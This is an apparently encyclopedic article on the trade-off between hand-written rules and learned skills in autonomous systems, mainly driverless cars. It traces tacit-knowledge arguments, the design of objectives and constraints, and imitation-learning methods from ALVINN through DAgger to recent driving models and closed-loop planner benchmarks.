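# Learned competence and explicit specification in autonomous systems, and the transfer of learned skills to new goals

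## Why some skills are hard to write down as rules

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions, such as a driverless car, a robot that folds laundry, or a software agent that plays a game or books a trip. Engineers can give such a system a skill by writing instructions, or they can have it learn from recorded examples and trial and error. Calculating a tax bill is well suited to written instructions because the tax code already contains every step. Driving in traffic and folding a shirt are poorly suited to them, although most adults do both without much thought. Most working systems combine the two methods, so engineers have to decide which parts of a task to specify and which to train. They also want to know how well a trained skill will transfer, for instance whether a car that drives well in Phoenix can drive in London, or whether a robot that has learned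 to stack plates can use the same dexterity for another job.

### A left turn across oncoming traffic

A car is waiting to turn left at a junction, in a country that drives on the right, and another car is coming the other way. The oncoming car, at distance *d* and speed *v*, will arrive in *d/v* seconds. If the turn takes *T* seconds, a programmer's first rule would be to go when *d/v* > *T* and wait otherwise. For a turn that takes 5 s and an oncoming car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), the turning car waits if the oncoming car is 60 m away, because it will arrive in 4 s, and goes if it is 90 m away, because it will arrive in 6 s.

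The physics is right, but a car that followed this rule would drive badly. One problem is choosing a value for *T*. *Baseline Analysis of Driver Performance at Intersections* (Stevens, Lam and colleagues, 2020), a report for the US road-safety agency NHTSA, reviews several attempts to measure it. Researchers who timed the whole manoeuvre, from the release of the brake until the rear bumper had left the intersection, got 5.2 to 7.8 s. Others timed only from the start of the actual turn until the car had cleared the oncoming lane, and got means of about 3 s, or 4.4 s when a pedestrian was present on the far side. The car 60 m away is an obstacle if *T* is 5 s but not if it is 3 s. Whoever writes the rule has to decide which interval to use, and then allow for the pedestrian, who may step out and leave the turning car stopped across the oncoming lane.

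Human drivers do not keep to one threshold either. In the road recordings that Stevens and colleagues analysed, drivers who turned left in front of an oncoming car accepted gaps of 5.0 s on average, and the figures for individual drivers ranged from 3.6 to 6.6 s. An earlier study of five intersections in the San Francisco Bay Area found that nobody turned when the gap between two oncoming cars was under 3 s, half turned at about 6 s, and everybody turned above 12 s. Most studies find that drivers accept shorter gaps the longer they have waited. They wait for longer gaps as the rain gets heavier. In one simulator experiment, they were more willing to turn into a gap of a given length when the approaching car was faster, a habit not worth copying. The programmer's rule still has some basis, because gap length is a good indicator of risk. In a sample of serious crashes of this type, the average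 gap was only 1.8 s.

But the rule has exceptions. A van in the opposite turning lane hides the road behind it, so drivers edge forward to see, which looks much like the start of a turn. Some drivers push into a gap that is too small and count on the oncoming car to slow. If it slows from 15 to 10 m/s, the 4 s become 6 s and the turn that the rule forbade was feasible; if it doesn't, the cars may collide. The rule treats *v* as fixed, but *v* depends partly on what the oncoming driver expects the turning car to do. A programmer can add a clause for each of these cases, but each clause needs its own numbers, and the clauses can conflict. After a long wait in the rain, one clause would shorten the acceptable gap and another would lengthen it.

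Economists know a truck driver's left turn against traffic as an example of what computers could not do. Levy and Murnane discussed it in *How Computerized Work and Globalization Shape Human Skill Demands* (2005), which adapted the argument from their 2004 book *The New Division of Labor*. They held that a computer can take over a task when the information can be put in a form it can use and when rules can express the processing. These rules could be deductive or inductive. A check-in kiosk follows a deductive rule when it looks for a credit card number in the reservation database. Software for the American mortgage company Fannie Mae follows an inductive rule, an equation estimated from a large sample of past loans that uses fourteen items on an application to calculate the probability of default. Levy and Murnane also counted neural networks as inductive rules. They argued that the left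 turn fails both conditions, and classed it as "pure pattern recognition", a category of tasks that no rule of either sort could capture, "at least today".

Levy and Murnane's claim covered learned models as well as hand-written programs, and the part about learned models has aged badly. About a decade after their 2004 book, Google's experimental car had driven more than half a million miles without causing an accident. The blog post *Reflections on the revolution in automobiles*, which quotes the book's left-turn passage, took this as a refutation, though it noted that a human driver had always been there to handle difficult situations. The MIT economist David Autor was less impressed. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), he wrote that the car compared its sensor readings with maps that people had prepared by hand, and called for its operator when the road did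 not match. He likened it to a train on invisible tracks. Its engineers had simplified the surroundings so that a less flexible machine could cope, as factory designers do, and Autor calls this environmental control. In 2017 Gill Pratt, the head of the Toyota Research Institute, still thought safe driverless left turns were five to ten years away, according to *Avoiding Left Turns* (2017), a blog post that reproduces a summary of a *Boston Globe* report. He said the obstacle was predicting what other people are thinking. Driverless taxis now make such turns with paying passengers aboard, so his range looks about right. Nobody has written out the truck driver's knowledge as rules, however, so Levy and Murnane's claim about hand-written programs still stands.

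### Where the rules run out

People often cannot explain how they do something they are skilled at. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "We can know more than we can tell", and such knowledge is usually called tacit. Autor called the consequence for computing Polanyi's paradox. Conventional programming means telling a machine exactly how to do something, so engineers cannot program a process that no one explicitly understands. His examples are small tasks, such as cracking an egg on the edge of a bowl or naming a bird from a glimpse. Similarly, a driver who has just turned left can say that there was room, but not how many seconds of room there were or how she weighed the rain.

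Builders of expert systems ran into this difficulty in the 1980s. An expert system stored a specialist's know-how as hundreds or thousands of if–then rules for tasks such as diagnosing infections or configuring computer orders. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed the specialist, turned the answers into rules, ran the program on real cases, and went back to the specialist with every mistake. The interviews were slow and often produced the textbook version of what the specialist did. New rules could also interfere with old ones, so checking took more work as the program grew. Edward Feigenbaum, who led much of this research at Stanford, saw acquiring knowledge as the main constraint on building these systems, and the problem became known as the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck". The machines could apply rules quickly enough, but they had too few correct ones. The systems did best in fields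 where specialists already worked with named findings and written procedures.

Even a driver who could explain herself perfectly would talk about cars, lanes and hesitation, but a camera delivers numbers. One colour frame of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels holds three million of them, and no short formula can extract the distance *d* and speed *v* that the turning rule needs. Levy and Murnane describe a janitor who walks into an unfamiliar room. A chair four feet high at ten feet casts the same image as a chair forty feet high at a hundred feet, because 4/10 = 40/100, and he uses his experience of how big chairs are to tell which he is seeing. Autor tries to define the chair itself. A rule that requires legs, arms, a seat and a back excludes chairs that have no arms or no back, but if the programmer makes those features optional, tables qualify too. Training on labelled pictures avoids the need for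 a definition, because the algorithm estimates which features make the label more likely.

Some skills are also hard to write down as rules because the rules would have to cover too many cases. A task analysis by the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) divides one version of the left turn, on a yellow light at a four-lane city junction, into five segments, from the approach to the turn itself. The analysts had to assume that there was no turning lane, that there was a car behind but none ahead, that the driver knew the junction, and that oncoming traffic would brake hard when the light changed. Changing any of these assumptions would mean redoing part of the analysis. If twenty such yes-or-no conditions matter, they combine in 2²⁰ ways, or over a million, and no programmer will think of more than a few hundred. Levy and Murnane give a similar example from car repair. When a new car has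 a dead power seat, the diagnostic computer checks the switch, the wire and the motor, because engineers foresaw those faults. If the cause is an unforeseen interaction between two electronic components, the computer finds nothing, and the mechanic has to reason from a similar earlier job.

Learning reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because situations that are rare on the road are also rare in the recordings. Autor reports that some computer scientists suspected machine learning would only be right on average, and would miss many of the most important exceptions. Image and speech recognition have improved greatly since he wrote, but the suspicion is still serious for driving, because good average performance over millions of uneventful turns is little evidence that a system can handle the one with the police officer in the road.

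The last difficulty is that people misjudge which skills are hard to program. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed what is now called Moravec's paradox, that getting computers to play draughts or take intelligence tests at an adult level is comparatively easy, while giving them the perception and movement of a one-year-old is difficult or impossible. Autor thinks Polanyi's paradox explains this. People invented arithmetic and logic to solve formal problems, so the procedures are already explicit and transfer easily to a machine. Seeing, balancing and grasping evolved, and nobody had to spell them out, so an engineer who wants to formalise them must reverse-engineer something people do without noticing. How hard a task feels is therefore a bad guide to how much code it needs, since long division feels harder than picking up a cup but takes far fewer lines.

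These difficulties call for different remedies. If the only difficulty were that drivers cannot explain how they drive, it would be enough to record them driving and train a system on the recordings. If the only difficulty were interpreting pixels, engineers could train the part of the system that recognises cars and hand-code the rules for when to turn. Endless exceptions are harder to handle with either approach, because someone has to find each exception before engineers can train on it or write a rule for it.

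### Knowledge that people already have in words

Systems need not learn every skill from examples. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati argued this in a column for *Communications of the ACM*, replying to Geoffrey Hinton's 2019 Turing Award lecture. Hinton had contrasted systems that learn from examples with systems whose designers give them task-specific knowledge, and had teasingly called the latter approach "intelligent design". Kambhampati accepts the case for learning where Polanyi's paradox applies, as in recognising a face. Nobody has a conscious theory of how to do this, and the field got nowhere by insisting on explicit knowledge. He objects to relying on learning for tasks that people do have a theory of, especially tasks that people designed. He cites a paper that trained a system to solve Rubik's Cube from billions of examples, although simple rules govern the puzzle. He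 has also heard of companies that turn their standard operating procedures into training data so that a model can learn them, which he compares to a new employee who refuses to read the manual and insists on learning everything by watching.

He lists other drawbacks besides waste. When a system forms its own representations from raw data, people have little reason to expect that they can follow its reasoning or contest its decisions. The system may also rely on the wrong feature. He gives the example of surgical ink marks next to harmless moles, which could mislead a commercially approved melanoma detector. He also considers the reply that human brains are neural networks too, and that learned systems may eventually share explicit knowledge as people do. He answers that this may happen but is a long way off. The column predates the language models that now routinely take written instructions,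 so the prospect is closer than it was, at least for software that works in text.

The cube example is weaker than it looks because the puzzle's rules define which moves are legal and what counts as solved, but not which move to make next (though people have written down methods for that too). Driving is a better example. People designed and published traffic law, so a car does not need a million recordings to learn that red means stop. If it learned this rule only from human drivers, it would also learn how often they ignore it. Kambhampati calls the principled combination of learning with explicit knowledge an open problem, and suggests that the explicit knowledge will often serve only as a starting bias that training refines.

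### Driving as a social skill

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, has a more radical reason for thinking that rules will not capture the driver's skill. *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, his reply to two reviewers of his book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is tacit for no deep reason, such as someone keeping a secret or nobody thinking to mention it. Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body, like balance on a bicycle. He thinks that both can in principle be made explicit. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and a person gets it by living among the people who share it. Collins thinks it cannot be made explicit "as far as we can foresee".

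Collins uses traffic as an example of collective tacit knowledge. Balancing on a bicycle is somatic, but riding it through a city takes a grasp of unspoken conventions that differ from place to place. The economics blog Knowledge Problem (2010) concluded that only humans can know these conventions, a stronger claim than Collins's own, which he hedges. In the passage that Cisco's *Tacit Knowledge* quotes from his book, Collins emphasizes flexibility, saying that driving a car in traffic requires a kind of learning that lets the driver change style to suit, for example, another country.

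The philosopher Charles Lowney (2026) argues in *The Rise of the Machine* that driverless taxis do not really prove Hubert Dreyfus and Collins wrong. He recalls that Dreyfus thought computers could never drive at all, because the skill could not be laid out as instructions, and that Collins thought they would never drive to a destination in traffic. In Lowney's view, neural networks resemble tacit knowing more than a rulebook, because they combine many small cues into one result through intermediate layers that nobody can readily spell out.

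That verdict is generous, since both claims have failed as forecasts of what machines would do. They may well still hold for what people can put into words, but this distinction creates a problem for Collins, who holds that building a machine that does a task is one way of making the knowledge behind it explicit. By that standard a robotaxi has made at least some traffic knowledge explicit, but its engineers cannot read the conventions off its parameters. Autor remarks on the irony that learning algorithms give programmers no explanation of their behavior either. A machine can evidently acquire a skill that nobody can put into words, even after the machine has learned it.

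Collins could reply that the service may be borrowing its social knowledge from the society around it, since people drew the maps and labelled the data, and the models learned from the behaviour of human drivers. The harder test would be the flexibility he wrote about. A person can hire a car in a country with different habits and adjust within a day, but only experiment can show whether a trained driving system can do the same. "Collective" knowledge may also be the wrong thing to look for. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013) argues that Collins's evidence shows only that people interact and learn from one another, not that a group as such holds knowledge. If so, traffic conventions are habits that individuals pick up from other individuals, and a machine with enough exposure to the same interactions might pick them up too. Sánchez-García and Araújo take a middle course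 in *Driving in Roundabouts*. They treat driving with others as an ordinary social expertise, and want developers of self-driving cars to work from a better theory of how people manage it.

### Policies, rewards and two kinds of transfer

A little notation makes the questions sharper. Write *s* for the situation as the system observes it and *a* for an action. A policy, π, maps the one to the other: π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the system takes action *a* in situation *s*. The rule *d/v* > *T* is a policy, and so is a neural network with a billion parameters. The world answers each action with a new situation *s′*, with probability *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*). A reward function *r*(*s*, *a*) gives every step a score. The expected return of a policy is the average total score it collects,

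*J*(π) = E[ *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + … ],

where *r*₀, *r*₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the discount factor γ (between 0 and 1) makes later rewards count for less, and E stands for the average over everything chance may bring while the system follows π in the world *P*.

Imitation learning uses no reward. It starts from a recording of situations and the actions an expert took in them, and adjusts π to make those actions as probable as possible. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, maximises the sum of log π(*a* | *s*) over the recording. The resulting policy copies any bad habits along with the expert's skill, and its training covers only the situations the expert encountered. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts π to raise the expected reward *J*(π). This requires no expert, but it does require a reward that reflects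 the desired behaviour and a setting where failures do no harm.

The score must be chosen carefully. Suppose that clearing the junction earns 10 points, each second of waiting loses 1 and a collision loses 1,000, with no discounting (γ = 1). Going now, with a probability *p* of collision, has an expected return of 10(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*, or 10 − 1,010*p*. Waiting 6 s for a certainly safe gap returns 10 − 6 = 4. Going now has the higher expected return whenever *p* is below 6/1,010, about 0.6 per cent, so a car that maximises this score would accept a risk of one crash in every 170 turns. With a collision penalty of a million, the threshold drops to about six in a million. The designer's choice of numbers therefore determines which gaps the car will take, even though neither version includes a rule about gaps.

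An explicit specification can therefore describe behaviour, an objective or a constraint. "Go when the gap exceeds 5 s" specifies behaviour and fixes part of π directly. A reward function specifies the objective and leaves the system to find the behaviour. "Never enter the junction on red" is a constraint, which rules out certain actions however much reward they would bring. A constraint differs from a heavy penalty because a system that maximises return will accept any finite penalty in exchange for enough reward, as the million-point penalty shows. Behaviour rules fail in the exceptional cases described above. An objective fails when the designer forgets to score something that matters, and a constraint fails when breaking it would be right, as when a police officer waves the car through a red light.

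Transfer also comes in two kinds. In situation transfer, the reward *r* stays the same and the world changes from *P* to *P′*, such as another city, unfamiliar objects, denser traffic, or a different robot body. The system then faces distribution shift, a difference between the situations it trained on and those it meets in use. In objective transfer, the world stays the same and the reward changes from *r* to *r′*. For example, the best turn for a taxi at a familiar junction may change if its passenger is late for a train or gets carsick, even though the other cars move exactly as before.

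A policy trained on a single reward has no separate setting for its objective, because training mixes the objective into the same parameters as everything the policy learns about how cars move. Designers who want objective transfer have to design for it, for example by making the goal *g* an input, so that the policy becomes π(*a* | *s*, *g*), or by keeping a separate model of the world and planning afresh for each reward. Moving a system to a new place often changes both its environment and its objective. A car shipped from Phoenix to London has to drive on new streets under new laws, and the turn across oncoming traffic is now a right turn. If the car then behaves oddly, an observer cannot easily tell whether the skill has broken down or still works but is being applied to the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

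## Learning to steer by copying human drivers

Engineers have tried behaviour cloning on vehicles since around 1990. A camera films the road, a sensor logs the position of the steering wheel, and a neural network learns to predict the steering position from the camera images. The method gives good results quickly on easy roads. Most of the later research deals with what happens after the network makes a mistake.

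### A van that learned in five minutes

Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) to steer a converted Chevrolet van. The first version, which he described in *ALVINN* (1989), had 1,217 inputs: 960 from a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels, 256 from a laser range finder, and one for whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image. These fed 29 hidden units and 46 outputs, 45 of which stood for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. This version did not yet copy a human driver. Pomerleau trained it on 1,200 artificial road pictures, because collecting enough real ones would have been too laborious. It then drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second. Another team at the university, using hand-written image processing on a faster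 computer, drove the same path at twice that speed. But Pomerleau pointed out that such methods had taken many months to develop and tune, while his training run took half an hour.

The artificial roads caused trouble when they differed from the real one. If they curved less, for example, the network handled sharp bends poorly. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau instead trained the network on live camera images and a human driver's steering. He also shrank it to 960 camera inputs, 5 hidden units and 30 outputs, with just under 5,000 connections. The network trained for five minutes while a person drove the van at about 4 mph. It could then follow parts of the road it hadn't been trained on, in varied weather, at the van's top speed of 20 mph.

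A competent driver stays in the middle of the lane, so the recording contains no examples of getting back there. Pomerleau's software created some by shifting each camera image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 25 cm, so that the van appeared up to 1.75 m off course. It then paired each shifted image with a steering direction that would bring the van back. Every real frame gave 15 training examples, 14 of them showing errors that the driver had not made. Pomerleau also kept a pool of 200 recent examples and replaced only 15 at a time, because otherwise the network would have lost its ability to steer around bends during a long straight stretch.

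The method could also fail at situation transfer on a single road, as Pomerleau reported in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. He trained a network to drive along a dirt road in one direction, with a ditch on its right. It drove well in that direction but swerved from side to side when he sent it back the other way. The road was hard to tell from the ground around it, so the network had learned to steer mainly by the ditch, which was now on the left.

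ALVINN also needed some hand-written parts. Pomerleau trained separate networks for different kinds of road, and combined a road-following network with an obstacle-avoiding one using a simple rule that lets the first steer unless the second outputs a sharp turn. He planned to have a module with a map choose which way to go at junctions.

### NVIDIA's 72 hours of driving

Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) at the chip company NVIDIA returned to Pomerleau's idea in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, with the benefit of 25 years of progress in computing. They wanted to avoid writing "if, then, else" rules about lane markings, guard rails and other cars. Their network had about 250,000 parameters and turned the image from one front-facing camera into a steering command. They collected about 72 hours of driving, mostly in New Jersey, and kept only the frames in which the driver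 was staying in a lane.

The recording car carried three cameras. The left and right cameras recorded off-centre views, and software approximated the views between them by shifting and rotating the images. The engineers labelled each off-centre view with the steering that would bring the car back to the centre within two seconds. They did not label the edges of the road, but the network learned to detect them, even on an unpaved track, because detecting them helped it predict the steering angle.

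To measure performance, Bojarski and colleagues first ran the network in a simulator built from recorded video. Whenever the simulated car drifted more than a metre from the centre of the lane, they counted an intervention and assumed that it would take a human six seconds to put right. With *n* interventions in *t* seconds,

autonomy = (1 − 6*n*/*t*) × 100.

If each takeover counts as six seconds of human driving, ten takeovers in 600 s mean that the car steers itself 90 per cent of the time. On real roads, the car steered itself for about 98 per cent of the time on a typical local drive, and it covered ten miles of a multi-lane highway without a takeover. At six seconds per takeover, 98 per cent still means one takeover every five minutes. The figure also excludes lane changes and turns from one road to another, including left turns across traffic.

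### How small errors grow

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out the standard explanation of why copying fails. Suppose a drive has *T* steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1, for instance 1 if the car is off the road. In the situations that the expert visits, the cloned policy picks a wrong action with probability ε. The chance of at least one error during the drive is then at most *T*ε. After the first error, the car may be somewhere the expert never went. The policy has no training there, so further errors are likelier, and in the worst case it pays the full cost at every remaining step, of which there are at most *T*. The cost added to the expert's own is therefore at most

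*T* × *T*ε = *T*²ε,

and in some constructed problems it does grow that fast.

A different bound applies if ε is the policy's error rate in the situations it reaches itself. Let *u* be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The added cost is then at most *uT*ε. For a drive of 100 steps with ε = 0.0001 and *u* = 1, the first bound is 100² × 0.0001 = 1 and the second is 0.01. For a drive ten times as long, they are 100 and 0.1.

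To get a low error rate in those situations, Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. The expert drives, and the engineers train a first policy on the recording.
2. That policy drives, and the software records every situation it gets into. In early rounds the expert may take some of the steps.
3. The expert labels each of these situations with the action she would have taken.
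4. The engineers add the new examples to all the old ones and train another policy on the whole set.
5. They repeat the process from step 2, and finally keep the policy that does best in validation.

One test of DAgger used a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. When the policy was trained only on the human player's laps, the kart kept falling off. More laps did not help, because they were all much alike and none showed how to recover. After 15 rounds of DAgger training, with one lap per round, the kart never fell off. In a Super Mario game, a policy trained only on an expert's play often got stuck against obstacles. The expert had always jumped from some distance away, so the recording never showed what to do right next to one.

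DAgger's guarantee is slightly weaker than *uT*ε because it adds a constant and requires enough rounds of training. If a single mistake can ruin the whole drive, *u* can be as large as *T*, and DAgger's advantage disappears.

Both formulas are upper bounds, and cloning may do much better than *T*²ε. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that the gap between the two methods is smaller than researchers had thought. They analysed the common form of cloning, which maximises the sum of log π(*a* | *s*). They assumed that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, that the learner uses one policy throughout the drive, and that the learner can represent the expert's policy. The learner's shortfall relative to the expert then grows only in proportion to *T*, as with DAgger. They derived this by considering whole drives. A drive that matches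 the expert at every step adds nothing to the shortfall and one that departs adds at most *T*, while the chance of departing falls as the number of recorded drives rises. Without further assumptions, consulting the expert during training cannot improve on this bound. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow with the length of the task.

Human drivers fit these assumptions poorly. They differ in how large a gap in traffic they accept before turning left, and a camera records little of what causes the difference. For experts who vary in this way, Foster and colleagues prove that growth with *T*² can be unavoidable unless mistakes are recoverable. They also expect that consulting the expert often helps in practice, for reasons that current theory is too coarse to capture. The shortage of recovery examples that Pomerleau noticed has persisted.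 *RAP* (2025), a paper on synthetic training images that take little computation to produce, still lists it as a fault of driving systems trained only on logs.

### Inventing the mistakes

DAgger is hard to use on public roads, because the policy has to make its mistakes in traffic before an expert can correct them. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), researchers at Waymo, the driverless-car company that grew out of Google's project, trained the policy on synthetic mistakes instead. Their network only had to choose where to go, because a separate perception system interpreted the sensor data and a separate controller carried out the plan. Even with this easier task, cloning alone could not handle complex situations after training on 30 million examples.

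The Waymo team therefore added synthetic perturbations to the recorded drives, and terms to the training objective that penalised undesirable events and rewarded progress. The perturbations made the penalties more useful, because a network learns little from a penalty for an event that rarely occurs in its data. The model handled complex situations in simulation and drove a real car. Pomerleau had needed only geometry to work out the right steering for a shifted picture of an empty road. In traffic the right response is less obvious, and the team had to specify part of the objective by hand.

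A simulator is another way to let the policy make its own mistakes safely. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of simulator that comma.ai built from recordings of real drives. One re-projects the recorded images to show the road from wherever the policy has steered, much as Pomerleau's software did. The other is a learned world model, a network that generates what the camera would see next. The company uses policies trained this way in its driver-assistance software.

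### Shortcuts in the recordings

Even with more data about recovery, a cloned network may predict the expert's actions from the wrong evidence, as ALVINN did with the ditch. Wen, Lin and colleagues studied a common case in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020). Giving the network earlier camera frames helps it judge how fast other cars are moving, which a single frame does not show. But the earlier frames also reveal what the expert was just doing, and drivers mostly go on doing the same thing. Suppose a car waits at a red light for 300 frames and then drives for 100. A policy that repeats the previous action is wrong on only one frame, the one in which the driver pulls away, but on the road it would never leave the light.

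Wen and colleagues looked for this copycat problem in six simulated robot tasks. They trained policies on pairs of successive observations and measured how well a small network could predict each next action from the previous nine. In every task, the clone's actions were more predictable than the expert's. For a simulated humanoid, the prediction error was nearly 40 times smaller. Policies with more repetitive actions earned less reward. One walking robot fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent, and some clones of a running robot never started to move. The researchers improved performance by adding a second network, trained to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features. They trained the policy to remove from those features any information that revealed the previous action but did not help predict the next one.

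Route instructions can also become a shortcut. The view at a fork does not show where the passenger wants to go, so a cloned policy needs the goal *g* as an input. This approach is called conditional imitation learning. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trace it in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey that runs from ALVINN to planners such as UniAD, which learns perception and planning together. Many systems receive the goal as target points, which are positions ahead on the intended route. Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, examined leading systems in the driving simulator CARLA and found that nearly all of them relied on these points to get back into the lane. A car that has drifted can head for the next point, which partly hides the lack of recovery data, but the policy also follows a point that lies off the road.

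Jaeger and colleagues found a second bias, in how the systems slow down. If the same scene leads to braking in some recordings and not in others, a network trained to minimise its average error will plan something in between, so the car slows in a way that is useful only by luck. Their own model, which uses more principled alternatives, scored 11 points above the best earlier work on one CARLA benchmark. However, *LEAD* (2025) reports that the reliance on target points persisted despite existing remedies, and attributes this to route information that was too sparse and poorly integrated into the network.

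### An open recipe from 2026

Shortcuts are hard to spot with an open-loop test, which compares the planned path with the recorded one, usually by the average distance between them. Suppose the human drove at 15 m/s and the policy plans a harmless 12 m/s in the same lane. Over four seconds it falls 12 m behind, an average error of 6 m. A plan that keeps the speed but drifts steadily 3 m sideways, off the road, has an average error of only 1.5 m. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026), a post by a research group that builds open driving models, cites this fault as the reason for NAVSIM, a benchmark that simulates each plan for a few seconds and scores its safety, comfort and progress. The group has since joined NVIDIA and a Hong Kong laboratory in organising a closed-loop contest in NVIDIA's simulator AlpaSim, where the policy's errors affect the situations it faces next.

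In November 2026 the group released a camera-only driving policy with 68 million parameters, together with its code, data and training recipe. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes the method. The policy receives the current front-camera frame and one from a second earlier, the car's own speed, and up to three target points 40, 60 and 80 m ahead. Training uses about 1,800 hours of public driving data and takes less than a day on one machine with eight high-end NVIDIA processors.

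The recipe has three stages, in an order meant to prevent both shortcuts. In the first, the network learns only perception, by marking out the road scene and the objects in it. In the second, the engineers attach a planner that also receives the car's speed, and the policy learns to drive without target points. They add speed late because it can cause the copycat problem, in which a policy simply continues at its current speed and brakes too late when the car ahead slows. In the third, they freeze the perception part and add target points. Even then, they drop each point with a probability of 91 per cent during training, so about 0.91³, or 75 per cent, of the examples contain none. Pomerleau had used a similar trick in 1989, when he fed random values into the input for the previous image's road brightness during early training so that the network could not simply copy that input to the output.

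KE:SAI also replaced the averaging planner with one that uses diffusion, a technique that turns random noise into one plausible plan. When drivers in the recordings go both ways at a fork, a network that minimises average error plots a path between the two lanes. The diffusion planner can learn both paths and plot one of them.

The group reports that its policy, using the same weights throughout, matches the best published systems on six benchmarks, among those that also learned only from human driving, without closed-loop training or tuning to a benchmark. Using one set of weights tests situation transfer, but only partially, because the training data include scenes from the families used in some of the tests. About seven hours of the data came from AlpaSim's own training scenes. The group also published a log of more than 50 experiments, including failed ones, which may save other researchers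 from repeating them.

KE:SAI reports that its small policy also beats NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 and its successor, version 1.5, in AlpaSim. Alpamayo 1 is a vision-language-action model, built on a network pretrained on images and text, that outputs its reasoning as text along with a planned path. According to NVIDIA, the pretrained network has 8.2 billion parameters and the part that produces the path has 2.3 billion, which together is about 150 times as many as KE:SAI's policy has. KE:SAI says Alpamayo 1 was trained on 80,000 hours of data, about 44 times as much as its own policy. NVIDIA released the weights but not the full data or the training recipe, so outsiders cannot tell how much those hours contributed. Most of KE:SAI's data come from the 1,727 hours that NVIDIA did make public.

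The result is good evidence that careful training can make up for a great deal of data, at least in this simulator. It is weaker evidence about the two models as products. IT-Online's *Nvidia's Alpamayo family accelerates reasoning-based autonomous vehicle development* (2026), published at the January launch, reports that NVIDIA intends Alpamayo as a teacher model from which developers derive smaller models for the car. KE:SAI's policy produces no written reasoning.

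NVIDIA also supplements recorded driving with training in simulation. It notes that most models of this type train open-loop and that their small errors can compound in use. Its AlpaGym software therefore continues the training with reinforcement learning in AlpaSim, where the model's own steering and braking affect what happens next. Developers then have to write a reward function, which cloning does not require. *DriveZero* (Wang, 2026) goes further and trains a planner without any human trajectories to copy.

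## Hand-written and learned planners compared on the same perception

When an end-to-end model drives into a parked car, either its perception missed the car or its planner failed to avoid it. Benchmarks that compare whole models cannot show which, because the models usually differ in both parts. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026), Andreas Look of Coburg University of Applied Sciences left the perception of UniAD, an end-to-end model, unchanged and replaced its learned planner with each of sixteen methods from robotics textbooks. Nine scored higher than the learned planner, and seven scored lower.

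### How UniAD works

Hu, Yang and colleagues introduced UniAD in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (2023), which won the best-paper award at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference. The model turns camera images into a view from above and passes it through a chain of modules that track the objects around the car, map the road, forecast how other road users will move, predict which areas they will occupy, and finally plan the car's path. The modules pass each other learned vectors called queries, which carry more information than a list of objects. Guan and colleagues call the design a conceptual turning point because it optimises perception and prediction to support the final plan, whereas earlier systems treated them as separate goals.

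UniAD's planner outputs six waypoints, the positions where the car should be at half-second intervals over the next three seconds. The planner is mostly learned, but a hand-written final optimisation step moves the waypoints away from space that UniAD expects other vehicles to occupy. NVIDIA's 2016 network went straight from pixels to steering, so it had no separate planner to replace. UniAD produces intermediate outputs that an ordinary program can read, such as the positions of cars and a mask of the drivable road.

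### Why open-loop scores mislead

*End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) points out that Hu and colleagues had validated UniAD in open loop but not in closed loop. OpenDriveLab, which publishes the model, lists an average planning collision rate of 0.29 per cent for version 2.0. In Look's closed-loop tests, the same version hit a car in 182 of 436 runs, or 42 per cent. His scenarios are deliberately harder, so the two figures do not measure the same thing. But an open-loop test was unlikely to reveal the problem, because the model never has to continue driving after its own mistakes in such a test.

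*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) measured how far a planner's open-loop and closed-loop scores can differ. It used nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. nuPlan gives the planner a detailed map and the true positions of everything on the road, so it tests planning alone. Scores range from 0 to 100. One of the paper's own planners, PDM-Open, was a small network that received the centre line of the route and the car's own recent motion, but nothing about other traffic. It had the best open-loop score in the comparison, 86, but scored only 50 to 54 in closed loop. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a car-following formula published in 2000, scored 38 in open loop and 76 to 77 in closed loop.

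In one scene, for example, IDM chose a different lane from the human driver, which lowered its open-loop score, but it stayed safely on the road. PDM-Open predicted the human's lane correctly, but its small errors compounded until it left the road.

Collision rates from open-loop tests are also sensitive to how collisions are detected. One of Look's textbook planners collided more often than UniAD's planner under UniAD's own coarse check (0.75 against 0.28 per cent), but less often under a stricter one (0.14 against 0.53 per cent). Most of the extra collisions came from two scenes with a stationary car, where the coarse check misplaces the car's outline.

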